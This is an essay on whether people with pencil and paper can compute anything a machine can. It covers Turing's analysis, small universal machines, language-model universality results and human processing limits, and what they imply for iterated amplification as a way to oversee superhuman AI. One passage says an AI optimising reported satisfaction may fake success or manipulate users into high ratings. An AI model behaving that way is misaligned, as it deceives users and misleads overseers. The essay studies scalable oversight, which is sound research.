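# Are humans universal computers, and what would that mean for amplifying human judgement?

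## What is the claim that a person can compute anything, and why does it matter for overseeing AI?

In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote in *Intelligent Machinery* that a man with paper, pencil and an eraser, under strict discipline, "is in effect a universal machine". He meant that such a person can carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough time and paper. Computer scientists call this ability computational universality. Some research on AI safety relies on a similar claim. The researchers want people to supervise AI systems that are better than people at the work being supervised. One proposal, iterated amplification, would have a large number of people (or models that have learned to imitate them) each do a small part of the thinking. Whether this can work depends on what people can compute in small steps, and on whether computing an answer enables anyone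 to judge it.

### Following a table of rules

An algorithm, such as the procedure for long division, is a finite list of instructions so explicit that nobody needs ingenuity to follow it. In 1936 Turing needed an exact definition of this idea to find out whether any definite method could decide, for every mathematical proposition, whether it is provable. He came up with the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one step at a time, by a finite table of rules. At any moment the machine is at one square of the tape and in one of a fixed number of states, and it carries only its state from one square to the next. The state and the symbol on the square determine which rule applies, and the rule determines what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, the tape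 and the reading head came from the teleprinter, but Turing's analysis began with a child's exercise book ruled in squares, and he wanted to capture what a human mind does when it carries out a procedure.

The complete machine below adds one to a number written in binary, where the columns count ones, twos, fours and eights instead of ones, tens, hundreds and thousands.

| State | Symbol on the square | Write | Move | Next state |
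|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek | 0 | 0 | right | Seek |
| Seek | 1 | 1 | right | Seek |
| Seek | blank | blank | left | Carry |
| Carry | 1 | 0 | left | Carry |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| Carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

Suppose the tape holds 1011, binary for eleven, and a reader puts a finger on the leftmost digit in state Seek. The finger moves right over all four digits without changing them and reaches a blank. The rule for a blank sends it back one square and switches the state to Carry. Moving left, the finger changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to 1, and the machine stops. After eight steps, the tape reads 1100, which is twelve. In general, a number with *n* digits, of which the last *t* are all 1s, takes *n* + *t* + 2 steps, so never more than 2*n* + 2.

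The table follows one in *Addition on Turing Machines* (2013) but adds a final rule for numbers made up only of 1s, such as 111, which becomes 1000 and needs a blank square for the new digit. The choice of starting square is arbitrary. Salisbury University's *Turing Machine Examples* (2016) starts the head of its add-one machine on the far right digit, and a machine that starts there doesn't need Seek.

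This machine can only add one. Each different job needs a different table, and there are infinitely many of them. But a table is itself a string of symbols, so one can write it on a tape. Turing's universal machine takes as input another machine's table and that machine's input, and does what the other machine would have done. Its own table never changes. It looks up the row of the other machine's table that matches the current state and symbol, makes the change given there, notes the new state, and repeats. In modern terms, the table on the tape is a program and the universal machine is a computer.

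Anyone who worked through 1011 by hand was doing the universal machine's job. They looked up a row, followed it, and looked up the next. They could have followed a table for playing chess or printing the digits of π equally well, though it would have taken longer. The 1948 sentence describes a person working this way under "strict discipline", which means they must follow each row exactly and do nothing else. They don't need to know that the table performs addition, and knowing it wouldn't improve the result.

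"Anything" here means anything that some Turing machine can compute. Turing concluded that no machine can decide, for every proposition, whether it is provable, so a person following rules can't either. In a 1937 review quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Alonzo Church described "a human calculator, provided with pencil and paper and explicit instructions" as a kind of Turing machine. Church's remark limits a person following instructions to what a Turing machine can compute, and Turing's later remark implies that such a person can compute all of it. Neither remark covers what people do when they are not following instructions.

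### Judging work one could not have done

It isn't obvious why a person would need to be able to follow any program in order to supervise AI. An AI system in training needs some signal of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. For Go, a short program can supply it by applying the rules to determine who won. For labelling pictures or driving well, a person can supply it by demonstrating the task or judging the result. For harder tasks, such as designing a city's transit system, setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, no program can score the result, and no single person can take in enough of the problem to score it either.

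There are two obvious ways around this, and both are bad. One is to wait and see, but evidence about the long-term health of transit systems takes about ten years to arrive, so learning is very slow. The other is to train on something measurable that usually goes along with the desired outcome, such as user-reported satisfaction. An AI system that optimises hard for reported satisfaction may learn to maintain a false appearance of success, or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

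Paul Christiano, who devised iterated amplification and was then at OpenAI, illustrated the difficulty in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. In his example, an AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the system could have done for her.

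Being a universal machine is not enough to let the overseer judge the system's design. Given the system's program and an enormous amount of paper, she could work through every step by hand, but she would end up with the same design and the same argument for it, and no more reason to trust either. To judge them, she needs steps that she can understand as she takes them. Iterated amplification is an attempt to provide such steps.

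### Amplification, and the tree of people it approximates

The method alternates two steps. In the amplification step, a person H receives a question that is too hard to answer directly, and has several copies of the current model X to help. H thinks of a useful subquestion, X answers it, H thinks of another, and after a fixed number of rounds H puts together an answer to the original question. Christiano and his co-authors write Amplify^H(X) for the person and the copies taken together. In the training step, X learns to predict the answers that Amplify^H(X) gives. The improved X then serves as the helper in the next amplification step, and so on. (A summary called *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* names the scheme after both halves, with "distillation" for the training step.)

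*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives an example of the amplification step. A person wants to know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, but the model can't answer that directly. So the person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. Together, the person and the model have answered a question the model couldn't answer alone, and the answer can go into the next round of training.

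At the start X answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone and X learns to copy the simplest answers. Once it can supply those, the person can use them to build slightly better ones, which X then learns in turn. Christiano and colleagues point out that X still has something to learn from a round in which ten copies working together do only 10% better than one. The copies can also take turns instead of working in parallel, and the person doesn't have to manage rivalries among them. The method does need a person who can coordinate several copies of X so that they do better than one. For the transit system, that would mean asking separately about costs, about risks and about which groups of travellers each design serves badly, splitting those questions again, and then deciding how much each consideration should count. That last step involves value judgements, and the hope is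 that X learns the person's values along with the skill.

The 2018 experiments tried the training loop on five artificial tasks. In one, the model is given a rule σ for shuffling 64 items and has to determine where an item ends up after as many as 63 applications of the rule. A splitting procedure halves the number of applications, with one extra application of σ when the number is odd. For example, σ⁴⁰(x) = σ²⁰(σ²⁰(x)), so the current model answers two questions about 20 shuffles, one after the other. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting procedure, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples.

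That is a respectable result about machine learning, but a hand-written algorithm, not a person, played the part of H throughout. Christiano and colleagues state that the experiments do not show whether humans can break interesting real-world tasks into pieces. In OpenAI's announcement of the method, Christiano and Amodei left human feedback to later versions. To assess the part of the proposal that concerns people, we therefore have to think about what would happen if the training worked perfectly.

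If it did, X would answer exactly as a person assisted by X would, that inner X would also answer exactly as a person assisted by X would, and so on down. Fully expanded, this leaves no model, only a person who answers a question with the help of copies of the same person, each of whom can consult further copies. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans consulting HCH". Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that training would reach HCH only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited time, so no real system will ever be one. HCH is useful because it lets us set aside the errors of machine learning. If this tree of people could not do some piece of reasoning, we should not expect a model that imitates the tree to be able to do it either.

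### Where amplification would stop

A process can improve at every round and still never exceed a certain level of capability. *Capability amplification* makes this precise. Amplifying a helper that does nothing gives the person H working alone. Amplifying again gives H with a helper that is itself only H. However many times this is repeated, copies of H in some arrangement do all the thinking, and under some technical assumptions the sequence settles on a fixed point much like HCH. No number of rounds will produce an ability that this fixed point lacks. Christiano calls such a barrier an obstruction, which is a division of all possible ways of behaving into a lower and an upper group, such that amplifying a member of the lower group never produces anything as good as any member of the upper group.

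He uses a toy case to show that obstructions can exist. A person's brain holds a random yes or no for every possible string of 0s and 1s, and the only way to get an answer is to dictate the string to that person at one digit per second. If each session lasts *N* seconds, no copy of the person hears more than *N* digits, so no number of copies can retrieve the answers for longer strings. The same person could give those answers in a longer session. Pen and paper don't help, because nobody has a program for working out the answers.

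His more realistic case is a textbook on general relativity. Each copy of H works for one day, and H has never met calculus. Perhaps nothing that one could show H in a day would make H understand the theory. A good textbook would then have to come out of a tree in which nobody understands the subject, with the understanding somehow spread across many copies who still manage to write correct individual sentences about it. Christiano's comment is that this sounds like a hard problem. Hubinger worries about intuitive flashes of insight: if difficult work requires them and trees of people can't reproduce them, amplification falls short. If, on the other hand, people can always break a task they cannot solve into easier ones, it should be able to keep up. (He adds that this need only hold for the people who would actually supply the training data, who could have been trained for it.)

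A ceiling on what amplified systems can do would be a safety problem as well as a limit on their usefulness, because other training methods may have no such ceiling. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano says that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem, since without it developers could go as slowly as they liked. Under that pressure, a developer who accepts only reasoning that people can follow in pieces may lose to one who rewards whatever works. The most capable systems would then be the ones that nobody can oversee. The risk therefore depends heavily on the question that opens Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality*, which is whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether there are kinds of reasoning that work but that humans fundamentally cannot understand.

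The title of that essay uses "universal" in a different sense from Turing's, and there is also a third sense. For Turing, a system is universal if it can run any program. For the physicist David Deutsch, people are universal because they can come to explain anything that can be explained. For Christiano, an overseeing system is universal if, for any given computation, it knows whatever that computation knows, a condition he calls ascription universality. He compares this with Turing's idea because a universal machine can run any other machine with only a modest slowdown, and he would like an overseer that needs to be only slightly more powerful than the system it oversees. But a person can run a program without knowing what the program knows. If the clerk with the pencil works through a chess program by hand, she will make every move the program would make, but she may not form any view on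 what a pawn is worth.

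## Does Turing's argument show that a person with paper can run any program?

In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing used "computer" to mean a person who does calculations. Duwell, in *Physics and Computation*, thinks readers often overlook this and get confused as a result. In Section 9, Turing analysed what such a person does at the desk, and used this to argue that a machine can do whatever a person can do by following rules. The claim that matters for amplification is the converse, that a person with paper can do whatever a machine can. It needs a separate argument, which is short and hard to dispute, mainly because the person needs to do so little.

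### The person at the desk

Turing wanted to show that his machines cover everything people would naturally call computing. He admitted he couldn't prove this, because any argument for it must rest on "appeals to intuition". So he described a person computing and tried to strip away whatever wasn't essential.

People doing arithmetic on a page sometimes use both of its dimensions, for example when they line up columns, but they never have to, so Turing replaced the page with one long strip of squares. He also assumed a finite number of different symbols, because with infinitely many, some would differ too slightly for anyone to tell them apart. He made this exact in a footnote, where he treated a symbol as a pattern of ink on a square and measured the distance between two symbols by the work needed to move the ink from one pattern to the other. Any infinite collection of such patterns contains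 pairs that are as close together as you like. The restriction makes little difference, since a person who runs out of symbols can use strings of them, as we do when we write 17.

The person can also take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can tell at a glance that one long row of 9s is a single digit longer than another. Turing also imagined a mathematical paper so long that it contains a Theorem 157767733443477. To match a reference to that theorem with the theorem itself, a reader has to compare the two numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil. Recognizing a long number is therefore a series of small steps rather than a single act, and a machine can carry out those steps too.

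The person's states of mind, like the symbols, must be finite in number, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. Turing thought this restriction was harmless too, because a person can avoid a complicated state of mind by writing more symbols on the tape. Finally, he split the work into operations so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In each operation, the person either changes one symbol or shifts attention to a nearby square, and may also change state of mind. The next operation depends only on the current state of mind and the symbols in view.

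A finite table can therefore describe everything the person does. Suppose she uses ten digits and a blank, sees five squares at a time and has a hundred states of mind. There are 11⁵ = 161,051 things she might see, and so 16,105,100 combinations of view and state of mind. A table with one row for each combination covers every step of every calculation she could do by rule. A machine with one state for each of her states of mind can follow the same table and do the same calculations.

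Turing offered another version of the argument for readers who may be uneasy about counting states of mind. A person can always stop work, go away and forget all about it, provided she leaves a note explaining how to continue. If she does this after every step, each note must contain instructions for doing one step and writing the next note. The notes then replace the states of mind, and the progress of the calculation is entirely on paper. A different clerk could therefore do each step.

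### From machines to people

Section 9 is the main support for what we now call the Church–Turing thesis, the thesis that a Turing machine can compute anything that an effective method can. "Effective method" is another name for an algorithm, as defined in the previous section. Duwell, following the philosopher Jack Copeland, adds two conditions to that definition. The method must give its result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error, and a human being must be able to carry it out, in practice or in principle, with only paper and pencil.

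There is good evidence for this besides Turing's analysis. Church and Gödel had each proposed a definition in very different terms, and all three definitions turned out to cover the same functions. In lecture notes from 2006, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no serious challenge to the thesis in the seventy years since its formulation. One challenge he considered unserious was a computer that would take one second for its first step, half a second for the next, a quarter for the one after that, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in two seconds.

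But none of this shows that a person can run any program. Section 9 leaves open the possibility that people can compute by rule only a small part of what machines can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* argues for the converse, that a person can compute by rule whatever a Turing machine can. A Turing machine's program is itself a set of instructions for an effective method, and a human being can carry out those instructions without any insight.

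Section 9 lists the person's limits, but the converse depends on what she can do. She must be able to tell symbols apart, find the right row of a table, write a symbol, move to the next square and keep track of the current state (in a note, if she likes). Anyone who followed the add-one table in the previous section has done all of these things. Since a Turing machine reads one square at a time, a longer program requires more of these operations, but never a harder one or a view of more squares at once.

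The Church–Turing thesis still matters to the converse in one respect, which is how much "any program" covers. A clerk with a table could not reproduce the work of a machine that could compute more than any Turing machine, but as far as we know no such machine exists. Aaronson regards quantum computing as a serious challenge only to an extended thesis about what machines can compute *efficiently*. So a clerk could also work through a quantum computer's calculation, though it might take her vastly longer.

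### The ideal clerk and the real one

Copeland's conditions, "without error" and "in principle", set aside most of the practical limits on a human clerk. Real clerks get bored, misread digits, run out of paper and die, and they can also refuse to continue.

These failings don't damage the claim equally. Death matters less than it seems to, because a successor can pick up the note of instructions, though a finite calculation can still outlast all the successors we could recruit. Error matters more, because one wrong symbol near the start can spoil everything after it. Refusal is a different sort of problem, since a clerk who dislikes where a calculation is heading may be able to complete it but choose not to. The definition doesn't cover willingness, so the claim that she can run any program describes her ability without predicting what she will do.

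Rejecting the claim on these grounds alone would be unfair. We call a laptop a universal computer even though its memory is finite, its parts wear out and its circuits occasionally make mistakes. We should make the same allowances for the clerk, at least when the question is what each could compute in principle. The clerk is far slower and makes far more mistakes, but these are differences of degree.

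Without paper, the claim is false. Suppose somebody taps on a table some number of times and then claps some number of times, and the clerk has to say, without using paper, whether the two numbers were equal. Let *N* be the number of states her mind can be in. There are *N* + 1 possible numbers of taps from 0 to *N*, so at least two of them, *a* and *b*, must leave her in the same state. If *a* claps follow, she will give the same answer whether she heard *a* taps or *b*, so she will be wrong in one of the two cases. A larger brain has a larger *N*, but the same argument applies. In computer science, a system with a fixed number of states and no other storage is called a finite automaton, and no finite automaton is universal.

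With paper, she can solve the problem by making a mark for each tap and crossing one off for each clap. A notebook with a fixed number of pages would not be enough, since it too can be in only finitely many conditions and so merely raises *N*. The clerk needs another sheet whenever she runs out, but never an infinite pile, just as a Turing machine's tape, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has only finitely many marked squares at any moment but can always be extended. No physical supply of paper can always provide another sheet, but any calculation that finishes uses only finitely many. Strictly speaking, then, a person is universal only together with an extendable supply of paper.

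### Might the mind do more than follow rules?

The best-known objections to Turing's picture come from people who thought he underrated the mind. Kurt Gödel accepted Turing's analysis of mechanical procedures, but in a 1972 note on what he considered a philosophical error in Turing's work, he objected to the assumption that the mind has only finitely many states. He argued that the mind is not static, because we come to understand abstract terms more precisely as we use them. In his view, the number of distinguishable states may be finite at every stage and still grow without limit.

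Turing's remark about writing more symbols on the tape answers part of this. If the growth follows a rule, a clerk can write down the rule and the new distinctions it has produced so far, and a machine with a finite table can do the same. If it follows no rule, the person is no longer carrying out a method laid down in advance, and section 9 was only about such methods. Allowing infinitely many states would also make the idea of a method meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that with an infinite table, some machine could print any given infinite decimal by having a separate entry for each digit.

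Turing may have left room for the kind of development Gödel had in mind. In section 9 he describes a sequence of 0s and 1s that records, for each number, whether that number describes a machine that will go on printing digits for ever. No machine can compute the whole sequence. Turing wrote that, as far as anyone knew in 1936, it might still be possible to find any given digit, but not by one uniform process. "An essentially new method" would be necessary from time to time. He took no position on whether people can keep inventing such methods indefinitely.

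The philosopher J. R. Lucas (in 1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (in books of 1989 and 1994) made the stronger claim that people can do things no machine can. Their argument relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Suppose a machine *M* prints theorems of arithmetic and never prints both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct from *M*'s rules a sentence *G* that is true exactly if *M* never prints it. He also proved that such a machine never prints *G*, so *G* is true. A person can follow this reasoning and see that *G* is true, even though *M* can never print it. Since the reasoning works for any such machine, Lucas and Penrose concluded that no machine is equivalent to a human mathematician.

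The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that the person has shown only that *if* *M* is consistent (never contradicts itself), *G* is true. A machine with the usual rules of arithmetic can prove that conditional too. To conclude that *G* is true, the person has to know that *M* is consistent. She may know this about a simple machine, but Lucas and Penrose need her to know it about a machine that matches her own mathematical abilities, whose rules might be far too complicated for her to survey. Human mathematicians also contradict themselves now and then, so the machine that matches her might not be consistent. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) made the more general point that Gödel's limits on machines do not show that the human intellect is free of similar limits.

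The reply seems to me decisive against the argument as a proof, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Duwell takes the Church–Turing thesis to be almost a definition of rule-following, and thinks it reasonable to expect that people can do more than Turing machines because they have insight. Aaronson observes that the thesis must also cover brains if we read it as a claim about physical reality. He adds that arguments against thinking machines, including Penrose's, tend to work equally well against thinking brains.

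Gödel, Lucas and Penrose all argued that people can do more than Turing's machines. The converse, that a person with paper can run any program, doesn't depend on whether they were right, because even a mathematician with unlimited insight can follow a machine's table of instructions. If Lucas and Penrose were right, amplification would face a different problem, since the model that learns to imitate the person is a program, so it couldn't do whatever the person does that no program can.

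### How little it takes

A person who runs programs by hand needs only one table, the table of a universal machine, and it can be small. Claude Shannon began the search for the smallest possible one in 1956, and in 2009 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published a universal machine called U₁₅,₂, which has 15 states and 2 symbols. Its full table is below. Each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, and a blank square counts as 0.

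| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, right, B | 1, right, A |
| B | 1, right, C | 1, right, A |
| C | 0, left, G | 0, left, E |
| D | 0, left, F | 1, left, E |
| E | 1, right, A | 1, left, D |
| F | 1, left, D | 1, left, D |
| G | 0, left, H | 1, left, G |
| H | 1, left, I | 1, left, G |
| I | 0, right, A | 1, left, J |
| J | 1, left, K | stop |
| K | 0, right, L | 1, right, N |
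| L | 0, right, M | 1, right, L |
| M | 0, left, B | 1, right, L |
| N | 0, left, C | 0, right, O |
| O | 0, right, N | 1, right, N |

This table has thirty entries, compared with six for the machine that adds one, but each entry is no harder to follow. On a blank tape, a clerk in state A writes 0 and moves right, then in state B writes 1 and moves right, then in state C writes 0 and moves left. The complexity is in the tape, because somebody first has to encode the program and its data as a string of 0s and 1s and choose the right square to start on. The clerk couldn't then tell whether the program she was running was a chess program or a language model.

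We can therefore test whether something could run any program, given unlimited storage, by checking whether it follows these thirty entries reliably. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, applied this test to Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a language model from Google. The model can only take in text of bounded length, so by itself it is a finite automaton, like the clerk without paper. Schuurmans connected it to an external memory that could store and look up strings. He wrote one prompt for each state of U₁₅,₂, with worked examples of how to evaluate an "if" condition. At each step a short program fetched the current prompt and filled in the symbol on the current square. The model's output then gave the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next prompt to fetch.

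Schuurmans turned off the randomness in the model's output, so the same prompt always produced the same answer. There were 29 cases to check rather than 30, because state F does the same thing for either symbol. The model got all 29 right. Every calculation that U₁₅,₂ can perform is a chain of these cases, so checking 29 answers establishes what the system would do in infinitely many calculations. The model did not need retraining, but the method failed with some other models, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to if-then-else conditions.

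One might object that the memory and the program around the model, rather than the model itself, made the system universal. Schuurmans had tried to avoid this objection by limiting the program to simple matching and substitution of text, which a finite automaton can do. But in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) conceded that the program weakened the result, and they removed the program. Instead, they used a long string of symbols as both the input and the memory. The model reads the two symbols at the front, adds its output at the far end and moves forward by one symbol, so it eventually reads everything it has written. The logician Hao Wang studied systems of this kind, called Lag systems, in 1963. Schuurmans and colleagues translated U₁₅,₂ into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and found a single prompt with which another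 Google model, gemini-1.5-pro-001, applied every rule correctly.

Sixteen of those rules add two symbols to the string, and the other 2,011 add one. The result depends on the sixteen, because without them the string could never get longer, and the model would have the same limit as the clerk with a fixed number of pages. The simulation is also very slow. When the string is 100 symbols long, it takes 200 steps to simulate one ordinary move to the left and 980,400 to simulate one to the right.

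Both results are sound, but easy to overrate. In each case the model only had to look up the right entry and copy it out, as the clerk does. Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine under the same arrangement. A 4-gram model is a table of short sequences of symbols that picks what to write next by looking at no more than three symbols, so it would not be a useful source of advice. The *‘computability’ directory* kept by the writer Gwern Branwen lists papers reporting that the card game Magic: The Gathering, flat origami and the office task-tracking program Jira can also simulate any Turing machine.

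So a universal system isn't necessarily intelligent. Universality doesn't distinguish a person from a 4-gram table, or one person from another. A ten-year-old who can follow the thirty entries above is as universal as a professor of physics. Two clerks who run the same program but hope for opposite results will write down the same answer, as long as both follow the table.

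## How much could a person compute in a lifetime?

A ten-year-old who can follow thirty table entries can in principle run any program, but her lifetime limits how many steps she can complete. If she becomes a full-time clerk and works 2,000 hours a year for forty years, spending ten seconds on each simple step, she will complete 28.8 million steps. That is enough for some useful computations but far too few for others.

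### Possible in principle, impossible in practice

Although no machine can decide, for every proposition, whether it has a proof, a machine can decide whether a proposition has a proof *n* symbols long. If we write proofs as strings of 0s and 1s, a clerk can write out every string of that length and check each one. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, takes the example from a letter Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1956. There are 2ⁿ strings, so a clerk who spent a minute on each, without sleeping, would need two years for strings of 20 symbols and two thousand years for strings of 30. For strings of 1,000 symbols, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before even a computer had finished.

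Adding people barely helps, because doubling their number allows only one more symbol in the same time. All eight billion people alive would manage about 33 more symbols than the lone clerk.

Long multiplication, by contrast, takes about *n*² steps for two numbers of *n* digits, so multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes about a million. Our clerk could do that in under a year and a half. Computer scientists generally call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*², and inefficient if the number grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Aaronson admits that this can mislead, since a method that took *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would count as efficient but be useless. He defends the distinction because it has so often matched what is practical.

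If we ignore limits on time and memory, it is too easy to show that something is computable. Aaronson supposes that two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits (0s and 1s) before one concludes that the other is conscious. In principle, a table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable reply next to each. A clerk could hold any such conversation by looking up the replies. Turing's theory allows this because the table is finite, but the table would not fit inside the observed universe. To find out what people could contribute to a real computation, we need to know how fast they work.

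### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed measurements from most of a century and estimated that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits can specify one of 1,024 equally likely options. To explain the figure, Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that there are on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters a typist could produce in the next second.

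Measuring such a rate requires a task that determines which differences between actions matter. In typing, the choice of key matters, but small differences in how hard it is pressed don't. Zheng and Meister define the information as *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*), where *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about the person's next action *A*, and *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty that remains once you know *C*, the task and everything the person has done so far. If the person makes no mistakes, the second term is zero, because the task fixes the right action.

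An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. People memorise information at similar rates, so slow fingers are not the main reason for the low figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 12 bits per second. One memory champion learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second, and another memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds, or about 18 bits per second.

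"About 10" describes these results only loosely. Zheng and Meister's own list includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading English and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. They also cite 39 for speech in 17 languages, though they say the true rate is lower because that calculation did not account for much of the redundancy in language. Even 50 is tiny next to the 1.6 billion bits per second they estimate the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit.

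They considered several ways the estimate might be too low. Photographic memory would break the limit, but the evidence for it is weak, and anyone who had it should be winning memory contests. A 1970 report implied a rate of 100 bits per second in one subject, but no later reports have supported it. Our eyes resolve fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so the feeling that we see a whole scene sharply is misleading.

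Another objection is that the estimate leaves out what the brain does unconsciously. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals that keep us standing and let us recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. However, he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that the measurements all come from people acting through an ordinary body. Jiang considers it still an empirical question whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs inside the head.

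None of this helps the clerk much, because her job consists of reading and writing symbols. To multiply two 16-bit numbers (about five decimal digits each), she must read 32 bits, and at 10 bits per second the reading alone takes about three seconds. So ten seconds for the whole multiplication is optimistic.

The figure of 10 bits per second measures how quickly people make choices that affect a task, not how fast the brain computes, and a single choice can depend on a great deal of processing. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, an image-recognition network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its answer contains only 10 bits, but the network processes a 1.2-million-bit image with 650,000 artificial neurons to produce it. A person who glances at a photograph and says "a heron" also gives a short answer that would take a very long time to work out with a pencil. People are slow at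 arithmetic partly because it doesn't use the processing that lets them recognize a heron at a glance.

### What fits in one mind

A person can also keep very little in mind at once. Working memory holds whatever we are thinking about, and in a 2001 review the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated its capacity at about four chunks. A chunk is any familiar unit, so the letters F, B and I can count as one. His estimate comes from experiments that prevent people from rehearsing the items or grouping them into larger units. For example, the experimenter briefly shows coloured squares and then asks whether one has changed, or reads out a list of digits that stops without warning.

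Zheng and Meister add that conscious thought seems to be strictly serial. Someone who faces two competing tasks has to delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time.

The clerk needs fewer than four chunks to follow a table of rules, but four may be too few to judge a design in which twenty considerations all affect one another. Even with all twenty listed on paper, she can think about only a few at once.

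### A chess move and a word

In the late 1940s, Turing and the mathematician David Champernowne wrote a chess program that no computer could yet run. Whoever followed its rules had to consider each possible move and the opponent's replies, follow exchanges of pieces further, and score the resulting positions. In 1952 Turing did this on paper in a game against a colleague, Alick Glennie. The program lost, and each of its moves reportedly took Turing about half an hour to work out.

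Our clerk could take only 180 steps in half an hour. Turing could manage in that time because he had kept the program small and knew chess. A person looking at a board can see in a moment that a knight can take a bishop, which a Turing machine would need a long series of steps along its tape to work out.

A language model has no such convenient steps. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it turns the text so far into lists of numbers, then repeatedly multiplies them by its parameters (numbers fixed during training) and adds up the products. Each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 7 billion multiply-and-add steps per token. At ten seconds per step, a single token would take a person about 2,200 years of nonstop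 work, or 243 careers on our clerk's working hours.

This assumes she can multiply. If she had to use the thirty-entry table of U₁₅,₂ instead, every multiplication would become a long computation. In the Lag system built from that table, simulating a single move to the right on a string of 100 symbols would take her almost four months.

She couldn't even read the model in her lifetime. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 14 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in information day and night for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. They describe this as the pace of a card-memorising champion, but their calculation uses 10 bits per second. At the champion's rate of 18 bits per second, the total would be about 7 gigabytes, or half the model.

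### Adding people and paper

Paper solves the storage problem. At 500 parameters to a page, the model would fill 14 million pages, a large but possible library. More people can also share much of the work, because many of the multiplications don't depend on one another.

Suppose a computation has *W* steps in total, and its longest chain of steps that must follow one another has length *D*. No number of people can finish it in less time than *D* steps take. If we ignore the time spent passing papers around, *p* people with a good schedule need at most about the time that *W*/*p* + *D* steps take.

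For the language model, *W* is 7 billion. The estimate of *D* assumes a typical design with 32 layers, each working on the results of the one before. Multiplying takes one step, and adding up 4,096 products takes twelve more, since clerks can add them in 2,048 pairs, then add the results in 1,024 pairs, and so on. A layer contains about six of these thirteen-step stages, one after another, so *D* is roughly 2,500 steps. The table compares the clerks, working in shifts around the clock, with a computer that produces 50 tokens a second.

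| Clerks | Time for one token | Time for a page of 500 tokens | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 years | 1.1 million years | 3.5 trillion |
| 1,000 | 2.2 years | 1,100 years | 3.5 billion |
| 1 million | 26 hours | 18 months | 4.8 million |
| No limit | 7 hours | 5 months | 1.25 million |

The first thousand clerks make the work a thousand times faster. Going from a million to an unlimited number makes it less than four times faster, because by then the clerks spend most of their time waiting for earlier results. They also can't start on the next token until they have finished the current one, because the model uses each token to choose the next. These figures are optimistic, since they leave out the time it takes to deliver messages among a million people and assume that nobody makes a mistake.

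More clerks don't give any of them a larger working memory either. Each of the million sees only two numbers and a running total.

### How slow is too slow?

How much of a slowdown from amplification is acceptable depends on what rival developers are doing. In 2018 Christiano discussed this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who doubted that the method could work. Yudkowsky had understood one version of it to require training a million separate predictors to be sure of including an honest one. He wanted a slowdown closer to 20-fold than to a millionfold, because he didn't believe a careful project could be so far ahead of its competitors. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly be fatal.

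Both were giving rough opinions, but the old rule that computing power doubles every two years gives a sense of the sizes involved. By that rule, a developer whose method is ten times slower than that of a rival with the same budget is almost seven years behind, and one whose method is a million times slower is forty years behind.

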